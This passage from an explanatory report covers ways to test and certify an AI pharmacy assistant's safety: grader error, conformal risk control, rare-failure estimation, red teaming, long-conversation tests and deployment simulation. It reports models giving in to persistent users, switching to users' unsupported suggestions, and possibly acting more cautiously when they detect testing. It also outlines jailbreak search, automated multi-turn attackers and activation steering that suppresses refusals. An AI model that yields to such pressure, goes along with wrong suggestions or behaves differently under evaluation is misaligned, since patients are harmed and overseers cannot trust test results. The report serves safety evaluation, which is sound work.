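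*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such borrowing can cause serious errors. The correction divides by s − f, so it becomes unstable when the grader is weak. On biology exam questions, one grader's s − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Using one model's calibration for both could lead an evaluator to conclude with confidence that the better model was worse.

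### How accurate the graders are

Automatic graders can match physicians when the criteria are clear. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a grader agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgments, while individual physicians agreed with their colleagues 92.3% of the time on average. The researchers warn against concluding that the grader is better, because the physicians often disagreed about how an answer had applied the evidence. Jamil and Schmitt's physicians also initially agreed on only 92.2% of replies. Even a grader that agrees this closely with physicians may miss the same errors they do.

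*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Dosing advice resembles advice in regulated fields, since a dangerous reply can look professional.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised graders on replies from models under attack and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. People labelled 6,642 replies that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them harmful. This selection makes the task unusually hard, so the four graders would probably do better on ordinary traffic. It also prevents the study from measuring how many harmful replies the other grader missed, which is the figure that matters most for claim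 B.

### Letting the assistant decline

Conformal risk control changes the system as well as measuring it. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, describe it as a gate that releases a reply, withholds it or passes the case to someone else. The gate needs a score for each reply, such as how closely it agrees with other replies to the same question. The pharmacy would collect n labelled conversations and choose the loosest threshold that satisfies:

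(failures released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ tolerated rate

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next conversation is a failure. Even if the gate releases no failures, claim B needs 99,999 labelled conversations. This is fewer than 300,000 because the guarantee is weaker. It limits the failure rate averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, without giving 95% confidence in the particular threshold the pharmacy ends up with. The guarantee also requires future conversations to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning their order carries no information. A new group of customers would break this condition.

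Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a stricter version that limits the failure rate among released replies, at a stated confidence. If a model fails at rate μ and the target is α, any such gate must withhold at least this share of replies:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model that is wrong 24% of the time must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to reduce the error rate among the rest to 10%. If the pharmacy's assistant failed in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the minimum share withheld to meet claim B would be only 9 in 100,000. Reaching that minimum requires a score that identifies exactly the dangerous replies, and available scores are far from that accurate. In Kotte's experiments, models reported average confidence of 74% to 97% on tasks where their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

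At strict targets, the best of Kotte's three methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) certified only three pairings of a model with a dataset when 20% errors were allowed, and none when 10% were. These tasks are harder than most questions people ask a pharmacy, but the targets are about 10,000 times looser than claim B.

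### Rates that no test can reach

Safety-critical software raised the same statistical problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether anyone could show that software meets the extreme targets set for some of these systems. Their work was prompted by a requirement for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

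They also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap, including the rate at which failures decline as developers fix bugs, models of how a system's parts fail together, and a record of good engineering practice. Combining these sources supports a stronger claim than any one of them does, but they concluded that that claim still falls well short of such targets.

Testing Claim B is feasible because its limit is 10,000 times looser and because conversations are short and can run in parallel. If the pharmacy wanted to promise fewer than one dangerous reply in a billion conversations, it would need three billion test conversations without a dangerous reply, equal to 250 years of its current traffic. Supporting a rate that low would require extrapolating beyond the test results.

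## Estimating failures too rare for a test to show

If one conversation in a million contains a certain failure, the pharmacy has a 63% chance of at least one such failure in a month of a million conversations:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

A test of 300,000 conversations, the size that claim B requires, has only a 26% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day. Researchers have begun to adapt methods from physics and structural engineering to estimate such rates, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

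### Rare questions and rare replies

An assistant can fail in 1 in 100,000 conversations in two very different ways. It might always give a dangerous answer to one unusual question, which only 1 in 100,000 customers asks. Or it might answer every question safely 99,999 times out of 100,000. The failure rate is the same because it is an average:

failure rate = average, over customers' questions, of the probability that the reply is dangerous

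Most safety tests cover many prompts but sample only one or a few replies to each, according to Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Testers who instead asked one common question a million times would probably find a rare dangerous reply to it, but they would learn nothing about replies to unusual questions.

To find out what this misses, Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test collection, and gave them to five models without added tricks. Each model first gave one deterministic reply per request, at temperature zero. The researchers then sampled 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, and another model graded them.

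| Model | Requests with a harmful deterministic reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B in the last column is the share of requests counted as failures, not the share of replies that were harmful. A request with a failure probability of only 1 in 10,000 per reply has a 63% chance of being counted. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when few replies were sampled per request, but after 1,000 replies it had failed on more requests.

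Grader error matters more with so many replies. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 safe reply in 10,000, 63% of requests that got only safe replies would appear to fail. The grader was probably better than this, because even if all of Olmo-3-7B's failures were false alarms, it would have wrongly flagged only about 1 reply in 50,000. Unless the grader made many more mistakes on Llama-3.1-8B's replies, most of the 74% must be real.

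The pharmacy could suppress rare replies by setting the temperature to zero. But *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that when replies are deterministic, an exploit works reliably once somebody finds it. A customer whose wording leads to a dangerous answer would also get that answer nearly every time.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Sampling 10,000 replies to every question is expensive, and it still reveals little about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing replies from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. For k replies, the estimate is:

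estimated failure probability = (1/k) × sum of [p(reply) / q(reply)] × h(reply)

Here p is the probability that the original model writes that reply, q is the probability that the altered version writes it, and h is 1 for a dangerous reply and 0 for a safe one.

Suppose the only dangerous reply to a question about acetaminophen is "two 500 mg tablets every two hours". The original model writes it with probability 1 in 10,000 and the altered version with probability 1 in 5. Each time the altered version writes it, the reply therefore counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. If it appears 20 times in 100 replies from the altered version, the estimate is 20 × 0.0005 / 100 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's failure rate. A sample of 100 replies from the original model would have a 99% chance of containing no failures.

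Testers have to sample replies because a model can word dangerous advice in countless ways. If only one reply were dangerous, they could look up the probability the model gives it.

Angell and colleagues make the altered version by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They compare the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction from the activations makes the model refuse less often.

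The alteration must be small because a reply's ratio p/q is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of 1.05, the reply's ratio is about 17,000, and one such reply could dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blend the two versions' token probabilities and can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that every later token has a ratio of exactly 1.

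On the StrongREJECT requests, the method generally matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked when the failure was making up an answer to a harmless but leading question, such as one about the mating habits of an octopus that does not exist. This failure is closer to the pharmacy's problem. The test used only 20 questions for each type of failure.

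The evidence is weaker for very rare failures. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary replies contain one failure on average, which is too few to check an estimate reliably. Angell and colleagues report estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which no sample of that size could check.

A pharmacy that rents its model over the internet usually cannot alter the activations, so the vendor would have to do this work. The experiments also cover only single questions. To test a whole conversation, testers would need a simulated customer to respond to each reply, and they would have to multiply together the ratios from all the turns.

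### Failures that the altered version misses

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered version rarely produces some of the original model's failures. Suppose the original model also gives a second dangerous reply, omitting a vital warning, with probability 3 in 10,000. The altered version gives it with probability 1 in a million. The true failure probability, counting both replies, is 4 in 10,000.

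In 9,999 out of 10,000 tests with 100 replies each, the second reply never appears, and the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000. In the remaining test it appears once, counts as 300 failures, and pushes the estimate to about 3, which is impossible for a probability. The method is unbiased because the estimates average to the correct value, but the pharmacy will run only one test and will probably get an estimate that is a quarter of the true rate.

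The testers could not tell from the sample that anything was wrong. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) stress that well-behaved ratios among the observed replies do not show that the altered version covers the unobserved ones. They also point out that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the failure to tune the altered version, and these are hard to get when the failure is rare.

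Their own method retrains the model's weights to raise a score that tends to be high when the failure occurs. The score can be broader than the failure. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete data, it could reward any reply containing a delete command. But the score must not be too narrow. If the pharmacy rewarded large doses, the retrained model would produce many overdoses but might never leave out a warning.

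Yang and colleagues tested this method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. Their simplest setting involved particular tokens appearing in the output. For the rarest events in that setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 replies per estimate, 95% of estimates of these rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Deciding whether a token appears is also much easier than deciding whether advice is dangerous.

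A cautious tester can draw half of the replies from the original model and treat all the replies as one mixed sample. This keeps every ratio at or below 2, so no single reply can badly distort the estimate. But a kind of failure that the altered version doesn't produce can appear only in the ordinary half, and ruling it out takes as many ordinary replies as before. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of replies needed to measure kinds of failure that testers know how to provoke, but not the number needed to rule out others.

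### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level)

Testers can estimate the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into more likely steps. They generate a batch of samples, score how close each is to failure, keep the top tenth, and generate new samples that score at least as high. They repeat this until samples reach the failure itself. Each step has a probability of 1 in 10, so five steps give 1 in 100,000. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating a probability that small this way takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for ordinary sampling with a 10% error.

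The method needs a score that rises as replies get closer to a failure. For overdoses, the score could be the number of milligrams per day that a reply recommends. A missing warning is harder to score this way because a reply either includes the warning or doesn't.

Liu and colleagues use a related method that always samples from the original model. At intervals, the method sorts partly written replies into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations. A rare but promising group therefore gets many continuations, each with a small weight, and the weights add up to the group's original probability. The estimate is unbiased however the testers choose the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it very noisy.

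With the same number of samples, this method came closer to the reference than Angell and colleagues' method did on three categories of StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B. But the failure probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, far above claim B's limit. In a test on a small story-writing model, where the probability was about 1 in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

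More importantly, it lets testers change their minds about what counts as a failure. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, the two methods that target a particular failure gave estimates about 60% too low, while estimates from Liu's method stayed within 15%. Being able to change the definition would help the pharmacy if it first counted only overdoses and later decided to include missing warnings.

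The lowest probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, come from *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), which tests a form of splitting that works on the model's activations instead of its text. Its estimates centred near the true values but varied widely, while an older method tended to overestimate. If missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, the older method may be the better choice.

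These experiments used models with one to four layers, random input tokens and a single output token. Some of the activations the method explores may not correspond to any text a person could type. Parulekar and Liu therefore offer the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certification.

Wang and colleagues apply splitting to jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to break its safety rules. They prove that, with 95% confidence, their estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This limits how far the estimate can overstate the risk, but a safety claim needs a limit on how far the true probability can exceed the estimate.

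### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

The methods so far estimate the risk of questions that testers thought to include. Suppose 1 customer in 50,000 asks a question that the assistant answers dangerously half the time. That question alone produces a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but a random sample of 10,000 questions has an 82% chance of not including it. Measuring the sampled questions more accurately doesn't reduce that chance.

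Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. Of 100 requests, 11 produced a harmful reply within 100 tries in their original wording, and 61 did so in their riskiest rewording.

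In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of unseen questions by extrapolating from the riskiest ones in a test. They call the probability that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every question in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
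3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

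Take a simplified example that fits the line to two points. In a test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest 1% have p of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have p of at least 1 in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so making the group ten times rarer shrinks the exponent by a third. Continuing the pattern gives:

| Share of questions | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
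|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

In a month of a million conversations, the pharmacy should therefore expect about one question with a 1 in 15 chance of a dangerous reply, although the riskiest question in the test had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance.

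Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and asked them of versions of Anthropic's Claude models. They used a small set of questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a question elicits the behavior being tested for) in a larger set. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried.

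The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence containing the dangerous information, which can be calculated in a single run of the model. A smaller experiment sampled full replies and checked them for a keyword, which is closer to real use. The forecasts remained accurate, though a keyword can also appear in a harmless reply.

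Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst risk among unseen questions, using importance sampling to estimate each question's risk. Their predictions were accurate, but they had randomly divided rewordings of the same 309 requests between the test and the unseen set, so most of the unseen questions closely resembled test questions. The pharmacy could not count on that resemblance.

### What a forecast adds to claim B

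Claim B limits the average risk, so the pharmacy has to add up the risks of all questions along the fitted line. In the example, the total is about 1.3 dangerous conversations per million, below claim B's limit of 10. But about nine-tenths of that total comes from questions rarer than 1 in 1,000, where the line is an extrapolation.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one reply in a large deployment would contain the unwanted sentence. Their forecasts from 1,000 questions were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. If a forecast of 1.3 per million were too low by that factor, the true figure would be 26 per million. To allow for an error of that size, the pharmacy would need a forecast below 0.5 per million. Even that would not give the 95% confidence that claim B states, because 20 is only the average error.

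Forecasting may not save the pharmacy any work either. Sampling 500 replies to each of 1,000 questions produces 500,000 replies to grade, more than the 300,000 conversations that can establish claim B directly. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this work by stopping early on questions that are clearly not among the riskiest. But for claim B as it stands, the ordinary test is the better choice because it gives a confidence bound without assuming that a straight-line trend continues.

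Forecasts are more useful for estimating rates too low for an ordinary test to measure, and for deciding when to stop a release. A forecast of 100 dangerous conversations per million would be a good reason to delay, even if no failures occurred in the test. The method also identifies the riskiest questions, so developers can fix the model's responses to them. They would then need to make a new forecast, because the fixes change the scores that the line depends on.

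### New users and new attacks

A forecast also assumes that the questions after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of questions and left changes in the kind of question for later work.

Suppose the pharmacy makes its forecast in March, and in June a nearby clinic starts sending dialysis patients to the assistant. They account for 1% of conversations, and the assistant gives them dangerous advice 1 time in 500. This adds 2 failures per 100,000 conversations, twice claim B's limit. Extending the March line would not reveal this, because the line describes only the March customers.

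If the pharmacy has tested a group of customers separately, it can adjust its estimate when that group grows. It multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's new share and adds the results. Wang and colleagues do this for hostile users. They use an automated attacker that revises its prompts over up to 20 turns. They estimate how often it succeeds at each turn and multiply that rate by an assumed share of hostile users, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

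Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. This is weaker evidence about rare failures than it seems, because the attack succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which ordinary sampling can measure easily. The overall failure rate was low only because the researchers assumed that few users were hostile. The pharmacy would have to estimate the share of hostile users for itself, and those users also adapt to the system they attack.

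Wang and colleagues' method converts a score into a failure rate using examples that a grader has labelled. When they switched to a different style of attack but kept the conversion fitted to the old one, the estimate was wrong by about 42%. After they refitted the conversion using labelled examples of the new attack, the error fell to 2.9%. The pharmacy could make the same correction only after somebody had discovered the new attack and collected examples of it succeeding.

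## Testing with hostile users and long conversations

An average failure rate is weak evidence of how safe an assistant is with a hostile user, who chooses each message after reading the last reply. Suppose a certain wording gets a dangerous answer from the pharmacy's assistant nine times in ten, but only one customer in 10 million would type it by chance. The wording then adds 9 failures per 100 million conversations, less than a hundredth of the limit in claim B, but anyone who discovers it can still get a dangerous answer nine times in ten.

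OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with and without an attacker who adapts. Without the extra filters that protect the released product, Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology. A hostile user with the same list would pick a prompt from the other 2.7%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 5.8% of the same prompts. OpenAI expected the low rate because it had instructed attacking models to write prompts that defeat its past models. A model's high refusal rate on old attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse new ones.

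In the adaptive test, the attacker can change strategy over several turns and make up to n attempts, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the model would pass a 100-attempt test only 37% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than this.

### What red teaming can show

When a red team finds an attack that works, developers can rerun the conversation and see the failure. The time the team took to find the attack gives a rough idea of who else could find it. But failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists, and neither does fixing the attacks that turn up.

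According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without changes. After OpenAI added protections, the success rate of the most effective jailbreak on a set of hacking tasks fell from 10% to zero. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI dealt with everything they found before launch.

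The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. AISI could see things that a real attacker could not, including the exact policy wording and the filters' decisions as it worked. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

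### How long safeguards hold out

AISI always gets past the safeguards it tests, so it also measures how long this takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

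That ratio compares two different tasks. The expert found and applied an attack that was already public for the earlier system, but had to invent one for the later system. If someone published the seven-hour attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it, unless the developer had already blocked it.

Results from 2026 are hard to add to this comparison. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot that spring. Hacking and biological misuse have different safeguards, so this result does not show that progress has stopped. Expert time is also becoming harder to interpret as software does more of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

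Safeguards can also be measured by how much money it takes to defeat them. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000. AISI had defeated the GPT-5.6 safeguards within hours, but with highly skilled testers and privileged access. Any one of these results alone could mislead a buyer, so a time or price should always come with a description of the testers and their access.

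The pharmacy also can't assume that a vendor's best result applies to questions about medicines. AISI found most progress in biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics, and often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas. Buying a more capable model may not help either. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. AISI attributes robustness mostly to the effort developers put into their defences.

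### Safety over 51 replies

Some users just keep asking, without any clever technique. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested how this persistence affects three open models. The two starting requests were for specialised medical advice, including medication dosing, and for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate safety classifier labelled each reply.

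For short conversations, the researchers built ten trees of possible conversations for each model and request. In each tree, the assistant wrote two replies to the request, the simulated user wrote two answers to each reply, and so on up to the assistant's sixth turn, which produced 2,048 replies. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 single paths per model and request up to the 51st reply.

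The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe:

| Model | Medical: 1st reply | 6th | 51st | Weapons: 1st reply | 6th | 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 46% | 28% | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 43% | 22% | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85% | 38% | 15% | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A test of first replies would have predicted very little of this decline. All three models had perfect scores on the first reply about weapons, but gave mostly unsafe replies by the end. On the medical request, Llama started with a perfect score and GPT-OSS at 90%, but Llama finished lower. A test of the first six replies would have caught most of the decline, but not all of it.

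These figures are shares of replies, but claim B is about whole conversations. A conversation with an unsafe 51st reply has failed, so at least 85% of Gemma's long medical conversations contained a failure. The share could be higher, because some conversations that ended with a safe reply may have contained an unsafe one earlier.

The classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on, which counts against the explanation that the user became more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's concessions stay in the conversation and encourage further ones, but they do not claim to have shown this. A message such as "and for someone heavier?" looks harmless but can continue a harmful request, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of repetition, length and earlier replies.

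The percentages depend heavily on the classifier, whose labels nobody compared with human judgments. A half-compliant reply after 50 hostile messages is much harder to judge than a plain refusal, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that specialised graders did little better than chance on replies from models under attack. The classifier may also have labelled some correct medical advice unsafe on the grounds that it should have come from a professional. The study used only two starting requests, so it shows that safety can collapse over a long conversation, but not how often this happens in general.

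### When a patient suggests wrong answers

Even users who aren't hostile can lead a model into errors. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) spread the options of multiple-choice medical questions over several turns, as a patient might raise one possibility after another. They tested 17 models on licensing-exam questions, entrance-exam questions and cases from medical journals.

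The model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer. If it chose correctly, the next turn suggested another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch. It passed only if it kept the correct answer to the end. In a second version, the researchers removed the correct answer, so the model had to keep choosing "none of the above".

On the licensing-exam questions, spreading out the options reduced accuracy by an average of 16.4 percentage points compared with showing them all at once. Correct abstention fell by 32.4 points. Every model did better when it chose between only two options in isolation, so the loss came from having to get every choice in the series right. A model that resists each wrong suggestion 95% of the time will resist three in a row only 86% of the time, because the probabilities multiply, which also weakens certificates over a conversation.

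Abstention is important in a pharmacy. Suppose a customer describes a small white tablet and asks whether it is their blood-pressure medicine. Many tablets look like that, so the assistant should say that it cannot tell. The customer then asks, "Could it be the thyroid one?" and later, "My sleeping pill, then?" Neither question adds information, but each gives the assistant another chance to agree without evidence.

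Guo and colleagues found that models switched from abstaining to the second suggestion at nearly the same rate whether it was correct or wrong, up to about 50%. The customer therefore learns almost nothing about whether the suggestion is correct when the assistant switches to it.

Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, but its abstention fell by 29.5 points. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better. The scoring is strict, since a model that switched wrongly could not correct itself later, as it might in a real conversation. But a patient may act on the wrong answer before the model corrects it.

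### What simulated users leave out

Salmani and Lewis could study such long conversations only because software played the user. Their long experiment produced 15,000 conversations and 765,000 replies, which would have taken a person typing one message a minute more than six years of full-time work. A simulated user also lets testers repeat the same situation with a new version of the assistant, although the conversation will diverge as soon as a reply differs.

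Persistence is the easiest human quality to imitate, but it is doubtful that the simulated user imitated even that well. The researchers told it what to pursue and made it continue for 51 replies. A real customer might give up after the second refusal, or come back the next morning and start again. A single simulated session also cannot reproduce contact that lasts weeks or months. Salmani and Lewis cite lawsuits and news reports about people who talked to companion chatbots for that long before they died by suicide, though these accounts do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths.

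Confusion is harder to simulate, because confused people do not know which of their beliefs is wrong. Suppose the assistant recommends 5 mL of a syrup, and a parent reads this as five teaspoons (about 25 mL) and replies, "Great, thanks." A simulated customer told to act confused may instead ask for clarification, which gives the assistant a chance to prevent the mistake. Testers can write this misunderstanding into the instructions, but only if they think of it first.

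Simulating distressed users raises a similar problem. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. Someone still has to decide how a distressed person would write, and a simulated user may express despair more clearly than a frightened customer who only asks how many tablets are in the bottle. Salmani and Lewis did not compare their simulated user with people, so their results cannot show whether human users would cause more failures or fewer. If the same model plays both the user and the assistant, the simulated user may also never ask the questions that the assistant handles worst.

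### Planning the pharmacy's search

The pharmacy needs two separate searches. For claim A, testers look for a single forbidden refill order that gets through. The ordering software should block such orders whatever the model writes, so the testers should focus on the assumptions behind the proof, such as the login and the staff who act on the assistant's messages. For claim B, the pharmacy should worry about ordinary customers who keep asking without hostile intent, such as a patient in pain who requests a higher dose for the tenth time.

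A reasonable plan might look like this:

| Choice | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Four security specialists with automated tools | Simulated customers, and pharmacists playing customers |
| Access | The checking code and the reason for each blocked order | The same as a customer's |
| Length | As long as the software allows | Up to 40 replies, after which the software ends the conversation |
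| Budget | 160 hours | 3,000 simulated and 200 human conversations |
| Stopping rule | All hours spent on the final version | All conversations finished, whatever they show |

The 40-reply limit matters because no test can cover conversations of unlimited length. The pharmacy should record when the first dangerous reply appears and whether the assistant recovers, as Salmani and Lewis recommend. It could also have the software add up warning signs over the whole conversation instead of judging each message alone.

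If all 3,000 simulated conversations start from different questions and none contains a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for customers like these. If 1 real customer in 200 is this persistent, a failure rate at that bound would contribute 5 failures per million conversations overall, half of claim B's limit. This assumes that failures are no more common with real persistent customers than with simulated ones. In the 200 human conversations, pharmacists can imitate difficult customers they remember and may find problems that the simulation missed.

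People and software also work well together in the search for claim A. When The New York Times visited AISI, the red team first questioned a chatbot by hand, then used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and eventually got the forbidden answer. The pharmacy's specialists could likewise find a promising weakness by hand and use software to try variations.

Searching for a single failure requires a different stopping rule from estimating a rate. AISI's optstop tool ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough, which can save a lot of computing when the aim is to estimate a rate. But in a search for one forbidden order, the result stays at zero until a tester succeeds, so the tool could stop the search too early. The pharmacy should therefore fix the testing hours in advance. If the testers succeed and the developers change the software, the testers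 should start the full 160 hours again.

If the search finds nothing, the pharmacy has to report what would have counted as a finding. The four private organisations that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to make the model do something that OpenAI's policies block and leave it able to do the relevant task, which for hacking was measured by a test of exploit writing. In its account of this search, OpenAI describes the testers' access but does not say how many hours they spent. OpenAI's own searches did find additional jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits, which it then worked to block, so one team's empty result did not mean that there was nothing to find.

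The pharmacy's report could read: "Four specialists spent 160 hours attacking release 4.2 in June. They could read the checking code but had no staff accounts. They found no way to order a refill without a verified identity and a valid prescription. They found two of the three flaws we had planted." The last sentence helps a regulator judge how likely the team was to have missed a real flaw. The next team should test with staff accounts, since this one had none.

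## Checking that tests resemble real use

Even if graders correctly find no dangerous dosing advice in 300,000 test conversations with the pharmacy's assistant, the assistant could still fail to meet claim B after release. Real customers may ask different questions from those in the test, or phrase them differently. The model may also detect that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and respond more cautiously than it would to a customer.

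A test built from customers' real conversations includes questions that no tester would think of, and it contains few signs that it is a test.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI describe a method of this kind, called deployment simulation. If the pharmacy wanted to replace the model in its assistant, the method would work like this:

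1. Draw a random sample of customer messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Fix a set of grading instructions for each kind, and have another model grade the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
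5. After release, grade real conversations with the same instructions and compare the result with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from four GPT-5 releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about the results of a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers improved the method and revised their forecasts after the model's release, but they fixed the final forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

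### How accurate the forecasts were

Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were very good and others were badly wrong. The table gives incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
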